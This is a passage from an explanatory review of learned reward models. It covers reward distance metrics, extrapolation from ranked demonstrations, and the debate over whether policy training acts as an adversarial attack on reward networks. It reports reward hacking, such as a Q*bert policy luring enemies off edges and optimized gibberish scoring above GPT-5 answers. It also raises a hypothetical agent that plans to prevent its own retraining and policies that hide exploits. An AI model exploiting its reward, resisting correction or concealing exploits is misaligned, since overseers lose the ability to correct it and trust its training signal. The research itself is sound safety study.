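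On a simulated robot arm, a policy trained on a reward learned from comparisons had a return of 33, while one trained on a reward learned by regression had a return of 82. The EPIC distance to the true reward was nevertheless slightly smaller for the reward learned from comparisons (0.165 against 0.182). DARD distances ranked the two correctly, at 0.064 for comparisons and 0.050 for regression. DARD assumes that the environment's dynamics won't change, and it becomes sensitive to noise where neighboring transitions have nearly equal rewards.

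Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances, called STARC metrics, that also ignore reward changes that leave each action's expected reward the same. They prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, the worst-case loss is small if and only if the STARC distance is small. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, one STARC distance correlated with the loss at 0.86, compared with 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD. STARC distances are less reliable when estimated from samples. On a simulated arm, the estimated distance between the true reward and a shaped copy was about 0.9 when it should have been 0, although the estimates still ranked the test rewards as expected.

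Such distances cannot detect errors on transitions missing from their test data. EPIC has a bound on the policy's loss, but the bound contains a factor K like the one above and holds only if the test transitions cover everything the optimal policies for both rewards would do. An engineer who doesn't know which states a policy trained on the learned reward will visit cannot easily check this coverage.

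Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage that matches the true reward in the maze except near one distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal. Policies trained on Mirage had a return of about −30, as bad as those trained on the worst adversarial reward. Yet its EPIC distance from the true reward was only 0.017 on transitions from random behavior and 0.00005 on an expert's transitions. The distance rose to 0.397 on a mixture of the two behaviors, which often got around the wall and then strayed from the goal.

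All these tests also had a true reward for comparison, but people who train a network on human judgments don't have one. Gleave and colleagues suggest comparing reward networks trained by different methods and placing more trust in those that agree. Agreement is weaker evidence when the networks share a pretrained model.

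## Can a learned reward be right about behavior better than any it was shown?

A reward network's scores on unfamiliar states can also be right, and some methods depend on this. They start from poor demonstrations and train a policy that outperforms all of them, and this policy usually reaches states that no demonstrator did.

### Learning from ranked demonstrations

Most inverse reinforcement learning methods fit a reward under which the demonstrations are nearly optimal, so a policy trained on it tends to repeat the demonstrator's mistakes. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, instead look for a reward that explains why some demonstrations are better than others. Their method, T-REX, takes short clips from demonstrations that someone has ranked from worst to best, and gives each clip its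 demonstration's rank. T-REX then trains the reward network on pairs of clips with the same Bradley–Terry loss that Christiano and colleagues used.

Some of these inherited labels are wrong, since a good playthrough can start slowly. For most Atari games, the clip from the better playthrough therefore had to start no earlier than the clip from the worse one. This rule also favors rewards that rise as a playthrough goes on.

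Each of eight Atari games had 12 demonstrations, which make 66 ranked pairs. Three simulated robots had between 9 and 40 demonstrations per dataset. All the demonstrations came from partly trained policies, and the true score determined their ranking. A new policy then trained from scratch on the frozen reward. The table gives distance traveled for the robots and points for the games.

| Task | Best demonstration | New policy |
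|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, 9 demonstrations | 12.5 | 46.9 |
| Hopper, 9 demonstrations | 3.7 | 15.1 |
| Ant, 40 demonstrations | 54.6 | 7.3 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 |
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 |

The policy trained with T-REX beat the best demonstration in seven of eight games and on seven of eight robot datasets. The game scores are the best of three runs, and the robots' reward included a hand-written penalty for effort, which by itself produced no forward motion. When novice human players gave the demonstrations, T-REX beat the best player in three of five games but scored 0 in Montezuma's Revenge, where the best player scored 2,600. When paid workers ranked the original demonstrations, their majority votes were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and the policy still beat the best demonstration in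 five of eight games.

Beating the demonstrator doesn't prove that the reward extrapolated well. On Hopper, generative adversarial imitation learning, which only tries to match the demonstrations, also beat the best demonstration on all three datasets. In Q\*bert, T-REX scored 32,346 against the best demonstration's 800, although its reward extrapolated poorly. The policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge.

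Brown and colleagues compared predicted and true returns on play much better than any demonstration. The predictions agreed well with the true returns in five of the eight games. In Space Invaders, the screen with the highest predicted reward showed every alien destroyed, which no demonstration had achieved. In Pong, however, the network gave higher reward to long matches without a clear winner.

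### Rankings from added noise

D-REX works without human rankings. In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019), a network first learns to copy the demonstrator's actions (behavioral cloning). The cloned policy then plays with increasing amounts of noise. In the Atari games, it took random actions 2%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the time, with 20 runs at each level. D-REX ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and trains a reward on this ranking with the T-REX loss.

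The resulting policies beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, all except Pong. But in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so did a policy trained only on a reward of +1 for every step it stayed alive, which makes those results weaker evidence for the learned reward. Enduro and Seaquest are better evidence, because the +1 policy scored 0 and 1 there while D-REX scored 248 and 801. The researchers also had to add a few recordings of doing nothing, ranked last. Without them, the learned reward was often slightly positive for staying alive, and some policies accumulated it by staying at the start screen.

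D-REX uses the order of the noise levels but not their size. Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, prove that with three runs, the loss puts the middle run's return exactly halfway between the other two. A run with 1% noise would get the same return as one with 50%, if the others had 0% and 100%. Their own method, SSRR, fits a curve to the relation between noise η and return:

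return(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

This S-shaped curve explained 99.6% of the variation on average across ten games and control tasks, compared with 81.2% under D-REX's assumption. To fit the curve without the true reward, SSRR first learns a rough reward and policy by an adversarial method, adds noise to the policy, and scores the noisy runs with the rough reward. It then trains a new reward network so that the total reward for each run matches the curve at that run's noise level.

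On the four-legged robot Ant, the best demonstration had a return of 1,202, the D-REX policy 2,185 and the SSRR policy 3,944. For both methods, Chen and colleagues used whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which requires knowing the true reward. They also taught a real robot arm a table-tennis stroke from five demonstrations. Its successful strokes returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrator's.

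Noise can't go below zero, so the curve provides no target above the noise-free policy's return. Any improvement beyond that return depends on how the new network extrapolates.

### Why a ranking can be enough

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state, and add up each feature over a whole run. Ranking run j above run i then requires

w · (Φ_j − Φ_i) > 0,

where w holds the weights and Φ the feature totals. Each such constraint rules out every w on one side of a plane. In the D-REX paper, Brown and colleagues estimate that each randomly chosen constraint halves the set of remaining rewards, so seven would remove more than 99% of it. Real rankings remove less when the runs resemble each other. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also treats comparisons as linear constraints that make the reward less ambiguous.

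Familiar states constrain the reward's weights, which then apply to all states. If a robot runs at 1, 2 and 3 meters per second and people rank the faster runs higher, the weight on speed must be positive. Any positive weight also ranks a run at 5 meters per second above one at 3. A ReLU network's output usually continues in a nearly straight line beyond its data, so it will often rank the faster run higher too. The slope doesn't need to be accurate, because any reward that keeps rising with speed trains the robot to run as fast as it can.

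This is correct only while the true reward keeps rising too. Suppose people value speed up to 5 meters per second, and each further meter per second lowers the true reward by 3 because the robot becomes dangerous. The three demonstrations and their ranking stay the same, and the best demonstration still has a true reward of 3.

| Robot's top speed | Learned reward at that speed | True reward |
|---|---|---|
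| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 8 | 8 | −4 |

The learned reward is the same in every case, and whether it helps depends on how fast the robot can go.

Features that rise together cause a different problem. If the faster runs also had higher leg swings, a reward for leg swings would fit the ranking equally well, and the policy might kick instead of run. The Pong reward for long games looks like this kind of mistake. Adding noise can help separate features, because a feature that is equally common at every noise level probably doesn't affect the true reward.

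The D-REX paper also gives a condition that guarantees an improvement on the demonstrator:

best possible return − demonstrator's return > d + 2ε/(1 − γ).

Here ε is the reward's largest error in any state, and d is the largest difference in feature totals between the trained policy and the best possible one. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the last term is 2, so the demonstrator must fall short of the best return by more than 2, which makes poor demonstrators easier to beat. But ε also covers unfamiliar states, so the theorem assumes that the reward extrapolates well and doesn't explain why it would.

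Comparisons between poor examples can improve language models too. Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward network. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the responses of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Its average on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, while the 3-billion-parameter model scored 57.5. Training instead on responses from much stronger models, with GPT-4o judging the comparisons, gave 63.0.

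For a simple classifier, training on the difference between a better and a worse teacher can provably improve a student that already outperforms both. If the better teacher's weights point even slightly closer to the correct direction than the worse teacher's, the difference between their weights has a component in the correct direction. The rest of the difference is error, so training for too long can undo the gain.

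A smaller experiment by Geng and colleagues shows that training on a preference for slightly more of a feature can push a policy far beyond the examples it was shown. They took a model that averaged 5.9 bold headings per response and trained it to prefer responses with three headings to responses with two. After training, the model wrote 81 headings per response, turning nearly every word into a heading.

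### Later tests of these rewards

A reward learned from the T-REX demonstrations can favor doing nothing. Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, sampled 200,000 rewards that fit the rankings and averaged each policy's return over them. In Beam Rider, a policy that never acted had a true score of 0 but an average predicted return of 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a policy with a true score of 2,587. The inactive policy's games lasted almost 100,000 steps, long enough for a small reward per step to add up. The researchers wrote this policy by hand to test for the flaw. Policies trained on the learned rewards didn't exploit it and scored above 5,500.

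Other studies trace failures to the automatic labels. *Communication Load Balancing via Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that T-REX's way of cutting clips mislabeled about 35% of pairs in a network-traffic task. A better sampling rule lowered this to 13%, and the reward then extrapolated better despite fitting the training data less well. D-REX also needs a competent cloned policy, and *Genetic Imitation Learning by Reward Extrapolation* (2023) reports that D-REX extrapolated poorly on HalfCheetah, where cloning had failed. The SSRR paper, *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, 2021), acknowledges that noise may do little harm unless it occurs in a critical state, and that noisy runs show only a narrow range of bad behavior.

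Long and competitive tasks remain difficult. In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) still used D-REX as their benchmark, and report that their method did significantly better at capture-the-flag. They attribute D-REX's weaker result to its rule that the better clip must start no earlier than the worse one. This makes the opening states score lowest, so the reward can't fall below its starting level when a team is losing. They also object that SSRR assumes the shape of its curve in advance. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) questions whether performance falls steadily with noise in complex tasks.

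The original successes hold despite these criticisms, but they were mostly on tasks where a short clip shows what matters. Researchers still use the T-REX loss. *TROFI* (2025), for example, fits a reward to a ranked part of a fixed log and uses it to label the whole log. This requires less extrapolation because the network scores only recorded states.

### What is lost by scoring unfamiliar states low

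A method that gives every unfamiliar state a low score would keep the running robot at 3 meters per second. This avoids a loss of 7 if the robot can reach 8 meters per second, but gives up a gain of 2 if its top speed is 5 meters per second. The policy could still improve by spending more time in the best familiar states, but not by reaching new ones.

Li, Jain and colleagues (2025) describe this penalty in *When a Robot is More Capable than a Human*, for a robot arm whose demonstrator used a joystick that moved it along only some axes at a time. An earlier method trains a network to output δ^n for a demonstrated state n steps from the goal, with δ below 1, and 0 for states the robot visits on its own. The reward for a step is the change in this output. With δ = 0.95, leaving the demonstrated route 40 steps from the goal gives a reward of about −0.13, which the robot recovers only if it returns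 to a state with a high output. The reward therefore discourages the robot from looking for shortcuts.

Their alternative fills in the outputs between familiar states. If the robot leaves the route 40 steps from the goal and rejoins it 10 steps from the goal, the states in between get exponents that fall evenly from 40 to 10, so each step of the shortcut earns a reward. States without a familiar state on both sides still get 0. On a real robot arm, a pick-and-place task took 12 seconds with this method, compared with 100 seconds with behavioral cloning.

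Pessimism about the reward can also lead to rejecting behavior better than any demonstration. In Breakout, Brown and colleagues trained a policy that scored 401 points, while the best demonstration scored 32. This policy's 5th-percentile return over the sampled rewards was −370, compared with 1 for a policy that never released the ball, so a cautious engineer using this measure would have chosen the second policy. No demonstration had reached the upper rows of bricks, so the rankings couldn't rule out that hitting them was bad. The researchers then added one game from each policy to the ranking, the first above all the demonstrations and the second below them. This raised the first policy's 5th percentile to 289 and lowered the second's to −13.5.

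## Is optimizing a learned reward the same as searching for adversarial inputs?

A policy that scores higher than every demonstration may have found better behavior or an error in the reward network. Some AI safety researchers expect errors because they see policy training as a kind of adversarial attack. The comparison is discouraging, since researchers have tried since 2013 to protect image classifiers from such attacks, with limited success. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists withstanding hazards and steering systems as separate problems, but if policy training is an attack, a reward network also has to withstand the policy it steers.

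Getting from the comparison to a bad policy takes four steps:

1. The reward network scores some states far too high.
2. The policy can reach those states.
3. Training takes the policy there before anyone corrects the network or stops the training.
4. The resulting behavior is bad enough to matter.

Most replies accept some of these steps and deny others.

### The two searches side by side

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to label a photograph of a cat as a toaster. Write x for the photograph, f for the network's toaster score and δ for the change to the pixels. The attacker's problem is to

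maximize f(x + δ) over δ, with size(δ) ≤ ε,

where ε is small enough that a person still sees a cat. A simple attack computes the gradient of f with respect to the pixels, moves each pixel slightly in the direction that raises f, scales the change back if it exceeds ε, and repeats.

Policy training changes the policy's weights θ instead, in order to

maximize J(θ) = average of R(s) over the states s that the policy visits.

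If the environment were a known smooth function that turned weights θ into a state s(θ), the chain rule would give

gradient of R(s(θ)) with respect to θ = (∂s/∂θ)ᵀ × (gradient of R with respect to s).

The last factor is the gradient an attacker on the reward network would follow. The first factor converts it into changes that the policy's weights can produce. Engineers usually can't differentiate through the environment, so they have the policy try actions and make the high-scoring ones more likely. That search needs only the network's scores, like an attack that queries a network without access to its weights.

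| | Attack on a classifier | Policy training on a reward network |
|---|---|---|
| What the search changes | one input | the policy's weights |
| What it raises | the score of a wrong class | the average reward of visited states |
| Limit on distance | ε, usually small | none, unless the designer adds one |
| Available inputs | any pixel values within the limit | states that the policy can reach |
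| Is a higher score an error? | yes, because the photograph still shows a cat | not necessarily, because the behavior may be better |

The limit ε on the size of an adversarial perturbation keeps the correct output fixed, so any change the attacker causes in the network's output is error. By contrast, the score a learned reward network gives a policy is the true reward plus an error, and training can raise either.

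Suppose a policy can reach 1,000 states, and the network scores each one as its true reward plus an error, where rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed. If the true rewards have a standard deviation of 1 and the errors 0.5, the highest score is about 3.62 above average, of which 2.90 is true reward and 0.72 is error. If the two standard deviations are swapped, the highest score is the same, but 2.90 of it is error. Optimization therefore most resembles searching for adversarial inputs where the network's errors vary more than the true reward does, which is more likely on states outside the training data.

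Even in the second case, the chosen state is actually better than average. The policy ends up worse than it started only if the overrated states are also worse than the familiar ones, as broken plates are, or if extreme errors are more common than in a normal distribution.

### What the policy can reach

Suppose a reward network scores camera images of 10,000 pixels, each with a value between 0 and 1. Suppose also that increasing a pixel's value changes the score at a rate of 0.01 per unit, upward for some pixels and downward for others. An attacker who moves every pixel by 0.01 in the direction that raises the score increases it by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, and the image looks the same.

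A robot arm with two joints can't set pixels one by one, because at any moment it can change the image in only two independent directions. If those directions were random, only about 1.4% of the gradient's length would lie along them. To gain the same 1 point, the robot would have to change a typical pixel by about 0.7, which would produce a completely different picture. Real joint movements are not random directions, because they move objects that the network learned to score. But the example shows why a policy is more likely to find a distant state with a large error than an ordinary-looking one with invisible changes. People are also more likely to notice the distant state.

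A language model can write any string of text, but training can reinforce only the responses it actually produces, so optimization is restricted mainly by how likely the model is to produce each response. In the simplified model of Shang and colleagues, a response that the reward network misjudges has almost no effect during a limited training run if it starts out rare enough.

Developers often add a further limit, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy then maximizes its average reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far its probabilities have moved. The best policy under this objective gives each response a probability proportional to

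(starting probability) × exp(reward / β).

A response with starting probability p therefore becomes more likely than typical responses only if its reward exceeds theirs by more than β × log(1/p). For a one-in-a-million response, that margin is 13.8 when β is 1 and 1.4 when β is 0.1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a margin of 1.4 means the network predicts an 80% chance that people prefer the response to a typical one, so a moderate error in the reward is enough to close the gap when β is 0.1.

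The penalty weighted by β discourages moving far from the starting model, somewhat as ε limits the size of the change in an adversarial attack, but it doesn't hold the true reward fixed. An excellent response that the starting model would almost never write needs as much extra learned reward to overcome the penalty as equally rare nonsense does.

### Incentive and ability to exploit a helper

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave, FAR AI, 2023) applies the comparison to AI safety methods in general. In its terms, the main system is the AI that acts in the world, and helpers are the networks that train or check it, such as a reward network. The risk that the main system exploits a helper depends on its incentive and ability to do so. That ability grows with the main system's computing power and its information about the helper.

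For reinforcement learning on a learned reward, Gleave rates the policy's incentive to exploit the reward network as high, its ability to do so as medium, and the overall risk as high. The policy is trained to increase the network's output, so training rewards it for exploiting the network. For imitation learning, he rates the incentive as low and the risk as low to medium, because the policy is trained only to match demonstrations, which also limits it to roughly human performance. A model used only to audit the finished system provides no training signal, but if engineers change the training whenever an audit fails, they still create some pressure toward exploiting that model.

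A simple system can exploit a learned reward. Gleave points out that the adversary may be an ordinary optimization process, and that most known attacks are much simpler than the networks they defeat.

His best evidence comes from the board game Go. He and his colleagues trained a policy to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. Training the attacking policy took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and the policy won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. It still won games when KataGo searched as many as 10 million positions before each move.

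The attack on KataGo resembles policy training more closely than an attack on a photograph does. The attacking policy could reach only positions that arise from legal moves, but no limit kept those positions similar to the ones KataGo had trained on. KataGo was vulnerable even though the attacker had to reach each position through play. However, KataGo is a player, not a reward network, and the attacking policy was trained to beat it. The result shows that reinforcement learning can find such errors, but not how common they are in networks trained on human judgments.

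### Will larger models become robust?

The argument fails at its first step if reward networks eventually stop making large errors in any state a policy can reach. Gleave takes this possibility seriously, noting that pretraining makes image classifiers harder to attack and that many vulnerabilities look like limits in capability that better training might remove.

Given the record up to 2023, Gleave had little hope of quick success. One of the best defenses with a mathematical guarantee correctly classified 77.8% of images from the standard ImageNet test under very small changes, and 54.6% under changes three times as large, which are still invisible to people. The best classifier at the time got 91.0% right without an attack. Gleave gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the problem before AI becomes powerful enough to transform society, 45% that they would solve it afterward, and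 35% that they never would. By "solved" he meant only that attackers can't in practice cause a catastrophe.

A defense can also look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. In the talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Nicholas Carlini describes a defense from a leading computer security conference. Following the gradient in the direction that should have increased the classifier's error made the classifier more accurate. Carlini changed one character of code to reverse the direction, and accuracy fell from 92% on ordinary images to 5% under attack. Similarly, a policy may fail to exploit a reward network because the search was poor, so its failure is weak evidence that the network has no large errors.

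These numbers are hard to apply to reward networks. Robustness to tiny changes is not enough, because a policy can travel far from the training data, but it can also be more than is needed, because many errors do little harm. Gleave gives the example of a self-driving car that earns 1 for reaching its destination, −10 for crashing and, through an error, 3 for circling a block where someone has put stickers on the road signs. The car will waste time circling, but it still has an incentive not to crash. In this case the first three steps hold and the fourth fails.

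### Correcting the network as the policy moves

Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, disputed the third step in an online discussion of Gleave's essay. If people keep labeling the policy's behavior, he argued, the reward network only has to be roughly right about what the current policy does, rather than about every input, and to stay right for the short stretch of optimization before the next labels arrive. Because new labels correct the errors the policy finds, poor robustness only means training needs more labels, which is a problem of sample efficiency.

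Greenblatt also doubted the fourth step. He expected the remaining failures to make systems less useful without making them dangerous. These failures don't require a very capable model, so they should appear early, and companies have commercial reasons to fix them. As far as he could tell, larger models were learning from fewer labels, and he saw no reason for that trend to reverse.

The Atari experiments of Ibarz and colleagues support the first part of this reply, since persistent exploitation appeared only with frozen rewards. The HalfCheetah results of McKinney and colleagues also support it, since samplers did well even when relearners did not. Greenblatt's argument requires only that the policy turn out well, and it gives no reason to think that optimizing against a frozen reward is safe.

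Gleave agreed with much of this. He wrote that with continued labeling, the worst outcome is probably a policy that keeps moving from one exploit to the next, which would be useless but not very dangerous. His main worry was the number of labels needed. Suppose a response can use any combination of 20 tricks, such as flattery or extra headings, and every combination gets too high a reward from the network. Twenty corrections are enough if each one trains the network to discount one trick, but about a million are needed if each one fixes only the exact combination that people saw. At 1,000 comparisons an hour, that would take more than 1,000 hours.

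Nobody in the exchange measured which case is closer to reality. Gleave pointed out that networks remain vulnerable after adversarial training, where engineers deliberately search for bad inputs and train on them, and he saw no reason for the accidental version to work better. He also expected developers to collect as few new labels as they could, because collecting them during training is inconvenient. Greenblatt could answer that existing assistants had improved a great deal with the labels available.

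The exchange also covers two cases where labels may not help. People can correct only the errors they recognize, and some outputs are too complex for them to judge. If other AI systems help them judge, those systems may have exploitable errors too. Gleave also worried that, after the correction, a policy rewarded for an exploit may keep some of what it learned and may become better at hiding it.

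Gleave suggested a training method that would avoid this last problem. Engineers train the policy for a while, have people label its behavior, update the reward network, then reset the policy to its earlier weights and repeat the same stretch of training. They move on only when people approve of the result, so the policy they keep has never been rewarded for the exploits found on earlier attempts. Gleave expected this to need many more labels than ordinary training, and thought the number of extra labels would be a useful measure of how serious the problem is.

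Greenblatt raised direct preference optimization as another possible solution, since it needs no separate reward network. Gleave suspected that it only hides the problem, because its formula is derived from the same objective of maximizing a learned reward with a KL penalty.

### Agents that search before they act

A policy that learns by trial and error has to visit an overrated state before training can reinforce it, which gives people a chance to see the mistake. An agent that plans with a good model of the world can work out that a sequence of actions would score highly without ever having tried it. People may then first see the mistake when the agent does something harmful, too late for new labels to prevent the harm.

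In the extreme case, the agent gets hold of the reward network's weights, uses gradient ascent to compute the state with the highest possible score, and plans how to reach it. This would literally be an adversarial attack, with no limit on distance from the starting input. When researchers compute the image that most strongly activates a classifier's output for a dog, they typically get a pattern with some doglike features but no dog. An agent might also predict that people will retrain the network after seeing its plan. If the current network gives a low score to a future in which that happens, the highest-scoring plan may include preventing the retraining.

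This scenario is hypothetical and might not happen, for several reasons. A network good enough to train such an agent may be accurate enough that the states it scores highest are also good ones. The computed image resembles a dog more than random noise does, and a better network might produce one close enough that the difference doesn't matter. The fourth step would then fail, although it's hard to know in advance how close the image would need to be.

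A designer could also score both the agent's actions and the states they lead to, and give low scores to any search for the network's errors. But this search is hard to tell apart from the search for good plans, which the agent is supposed to carry out. Alternatively, a second network could detect unfamiliar outcomes and block them. Recognizing that an outcome is new is easier than judging how good it is. But the agent's search would then favor plans that the detector wrongly classifies as familiar, and even a perfect detector would block good new behavior, such as a robot running faster than any demonstrator.

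### Should an agent aim at the score at all?

Turner accepts that an agent which aims at a high score will look for errors in the scoring, and concludes that nobody should build such an agent. In *Alignment allows “nonrobust” decision-influences and doesn’t require robust grading* (2022), he compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard at school, one who cares about working hard and one who cares about what his mother would rate as hard work.

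Both children may study while they are young. But as the first child becomes more capable, the plans his mother rates highest may be ones she misjudges, such as a very persuasive excuse. To keep him working, her ratings would have to be reliable for every plan he could think of. With only ten possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ plans. The second child has no reason to look for plans that fool his mother or himself, because those plans don't involve hard work.

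In Turner's account, a value is made up of many small habits of thought that influence decisions, so someone who likes candy would still like it after losing one of a thousand such habits. He writes that values "steer optimization; they are not optimized against", meaning that no part of the agent tries to maximize a value's output. An agent that wants diamonds and understands its own thinking would also avoid searches that are likely to turn up plans it would misjudge, because acting on those plans would produce fewer diamonds.

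This reply addresses the agent's own search through plans, but not the search carried out by training. Turner himself proposes to create the desire for diamonds by rewarding a pretrained model when it collects them. A robot trained on a learned reward may likewise come to aim at putting plates in the rack, without any notion of a score. But if it drops a plate during training and the reward network overrates the result, the update still makes dropping plates more likely, whatever the robot was aiming at.

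Turner's sketch of a planning agent, which he calls preliminary, still involves some selection for errors. The agent considers five changes to its current plan, adopts the first that it predicts will produce more diamonds, and repeats this until it finds no further improvement. Each round is a much weaker search than ranking all possible plans, but overestimates can accumulate over many rounds. The agent's safety therefore depends on which changes it considers and how well it predicts its own mistakes.

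He also quotes an unnamed correspondent, who objects that an agent can't be mistaken about its own values, but that those values may differ from what people wanted. From their point of view, the agent will then be searching for places where the two differ. Suppose a trainer mistakes a photograph of diamonds for real ones and rewards the agent for it. The agent may come to value photographs of diamonds, and will then produce them efficiently without fooling itself.

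Turner answers that this would not be an instance of the optimizer's curse, and that an agent can have different values from another without searching for ways to differ. A child who likes mocha, for example, isn't looking for ways to differ from a parent who likes latte. He concedes that an agent with sufficiently alien values, such as one that cares only about paperclips, would choose plans that are bad for people.

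A reader of the essay objected that the difference between the two children may not last, because a reflective agent could study its own habits, work out what they tend to achieve, and adopt that as an explicit goal to maximize. Another reader replied that people seldom do this, and that most children who learn not to kill and to be good friends keep those values when they later adopt a broader moral theory.

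If Turner is right, a reward network has to be accurate only about the behavior that shapes the agent's values during training, which covers far fewer states than all the plans the agent might consider afterward. But while those values are forming, the rewards still have to distinguish diamonds from photographs of diamonds, and when people can't label every attempt, a reward network has to assign them.

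## What do searches for high-scoring inputs find in current reward models?

Gleave's evidence that optimizers find large errors came from image classifiers and a Go program. Researchers have since run similar searches on reward models for language models and found that several leading ones score some text far too high. For those models, this establishes the first step of the argument that policy training is a kind of attack. The searches are weaker evidence on the second step, whether an ordinary policy would ever write that text.

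### Scoring every one-word answer

The most thorough search tries every input. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) scored every possible one-token answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, word fragment or symbol that a language model reads as a single unit, and each model in the study has a vocabulary of about 128,000 or 256,000 tokens. The researchers tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, nine of them from the top twenty of the public RewardBench ranking.

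The table shows two models from the same developer, one based on the language model Gemma 2 and the other on Llama 3.2.

| | Gemma-based, 2B parameters | Llama-based, 3B parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Best tokens | "LOVE" (4.6), "felicity", "wonder", "HOPE" | "freedom" (3.4), "LOVE", "LIFE", "CONNECTION" |
| Average score | −5.3 | −6.8 |
| Worst tokens | words for rape and murder, slurs, "Hitler" (about −9.6) | code fragments such as ".assertFalse" (−11.4), "homosexuals" (−11.3) |

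The highest-scoring tokens are good answers, although their scores are extreme. "LOVE" scores about seven standard deviations above the average token on the Gemma-based model, while the highest of 256,000 normally distributed scores would on average be at most five above the mean. The scores from all ten models had this long upper tail. A reward model can therefore give an input an extreme score because the input is exceptionally good.

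The clearest errors were among the lowest-scoring inputs. Words for minority groups scored as badly as words for atrocities, probably because words for these groups appear mostly in rejected responses in the training data. An optimizer gains no reward from these errors, but training on the scores still teaches a policy to avoid those words.

Christian and colleagues also compared the models with votes from a website where visitors choose between pairs of things, people and ideas. On a scale from −1 to 1, the rank correlation averaged 0.29 between a model and the visitors and 0.55 between two models. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first, another ranked "Sports bra" first, and another "Gödel, Escher, Bach". The visitors saw pictures and were not a representative sample, which may explain some of their disagreement with the models but is less likely to explain the models' disagreement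 with each other.

Some of this behavior comes from pretraining. Most of the reward models gave higher scores to more common words, a pattern that human comparisons do little to explain. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces a difference like the one between "freedom" and "LOVE" to the underlying language models. Llama-based reward models start out favoring words about agency, and Gemma-based ones favor words about closeness to others. More preference data weakened both biases, but some models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 comparisons.

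Christian and colleagues used the reward model's gradient to search for longer answers. On the Gemma-based model, "LIFE" between a bold marker and a full stop scored 9.4, about twice the score of the best single token. A longer answer, which praised "authentic Love" ungrammatically and ended "Cheers friend!", scored 9.7. For a question about the worst thing ever, one of the highest-scoring answers called the matter unmeasurable and ended "This famous response WINS!" Strings of meaningless code fragments were among the lowest-scoring answers, at around −16.

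### Random gibberish and optimized gibberish

A different reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, gave its highest scores to meaningless text. This 8-billion-parameter model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a language model by reinforcement learning to raise the reward model's score, but scrambled its output before scoring so that the reward model never saw ordinary language. The attack used only the reward model's scores, not its weights.

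They tested two ways of scrambling on 100 new prompts, with eight responses to each, and repeated the experiment on a related model based on Qwen3 instead of Llama 3.1. The table gives average scores and, in brackets, how often a response outscored GPT-5's answer to the same prompt.

| Text | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | 8.12 |
| Random tokens | −3.42 (0%) | −7.94 (1%) |
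| Optimized gibberish, first scrambling | 33.64 (97.6%) | 16.86 (97.9%) |
| Optimized gibberish, second scrambling | 43.78 (100%) | 14.81 (92.9%) |

One prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. GPT-5's story scored 30.63, while a string of repeated programming terms such as "Enumeration" and "BrowserAnimationModule", mixed with fragments of several languages, scored 43.75. Skywork-Reward-V2 is a Bradley–Terry model, so the table's average gap of 26 points implies odds of more than 100 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

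Random text scored about 21 points below GPT-5's answers, so the reward model does not score everything unfamiliar highly. On average it gives unfamiliar input a safely low score, and an engineer who tested it on random strings would conclude that it handles nonsense well.

The random scores also varied little. Among the eight random strings for a prompt, the best averaged −2.33 and the worst −4.16, which suggests a standard deviation of about 0.6. That puts GPT-5's average more than 30 standard deviations above the average random string. If the scores were normally distributed, an engineer would have to draw something like 10²³⁰ random strings to find one that good. But there are more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of that length, so even under a normal distribution an enormous number of them would score that high. The normal distribution is only a guess so far from the average, but the calculation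 shows why an engineer can learn almost nothing from random samples about what an optimizer can find.

Reinforcement learning can raise the score without first sampling such a string. Before training, responses under the second scrambling averaged −18.15, lower than random tokens, but nine of the 800 responses (1.1%) already outscored GPT-5's answers. Training could reinforce whatever the higher-scoring responses had in common, then repeat the process. The difference between −18.15 and −3.42 also shows that this reward model has no single default score for nonsense.

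Zhang and colleagues conclude that the high scores depend on length. They cut off the ends of the responses from the first scrambling and scored what was left. The first 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, well below GPT-5's answers, while the full 2,048 scored over 30. But this also removes each response's ending, so the last 256 tokens may matter because of what they contain.

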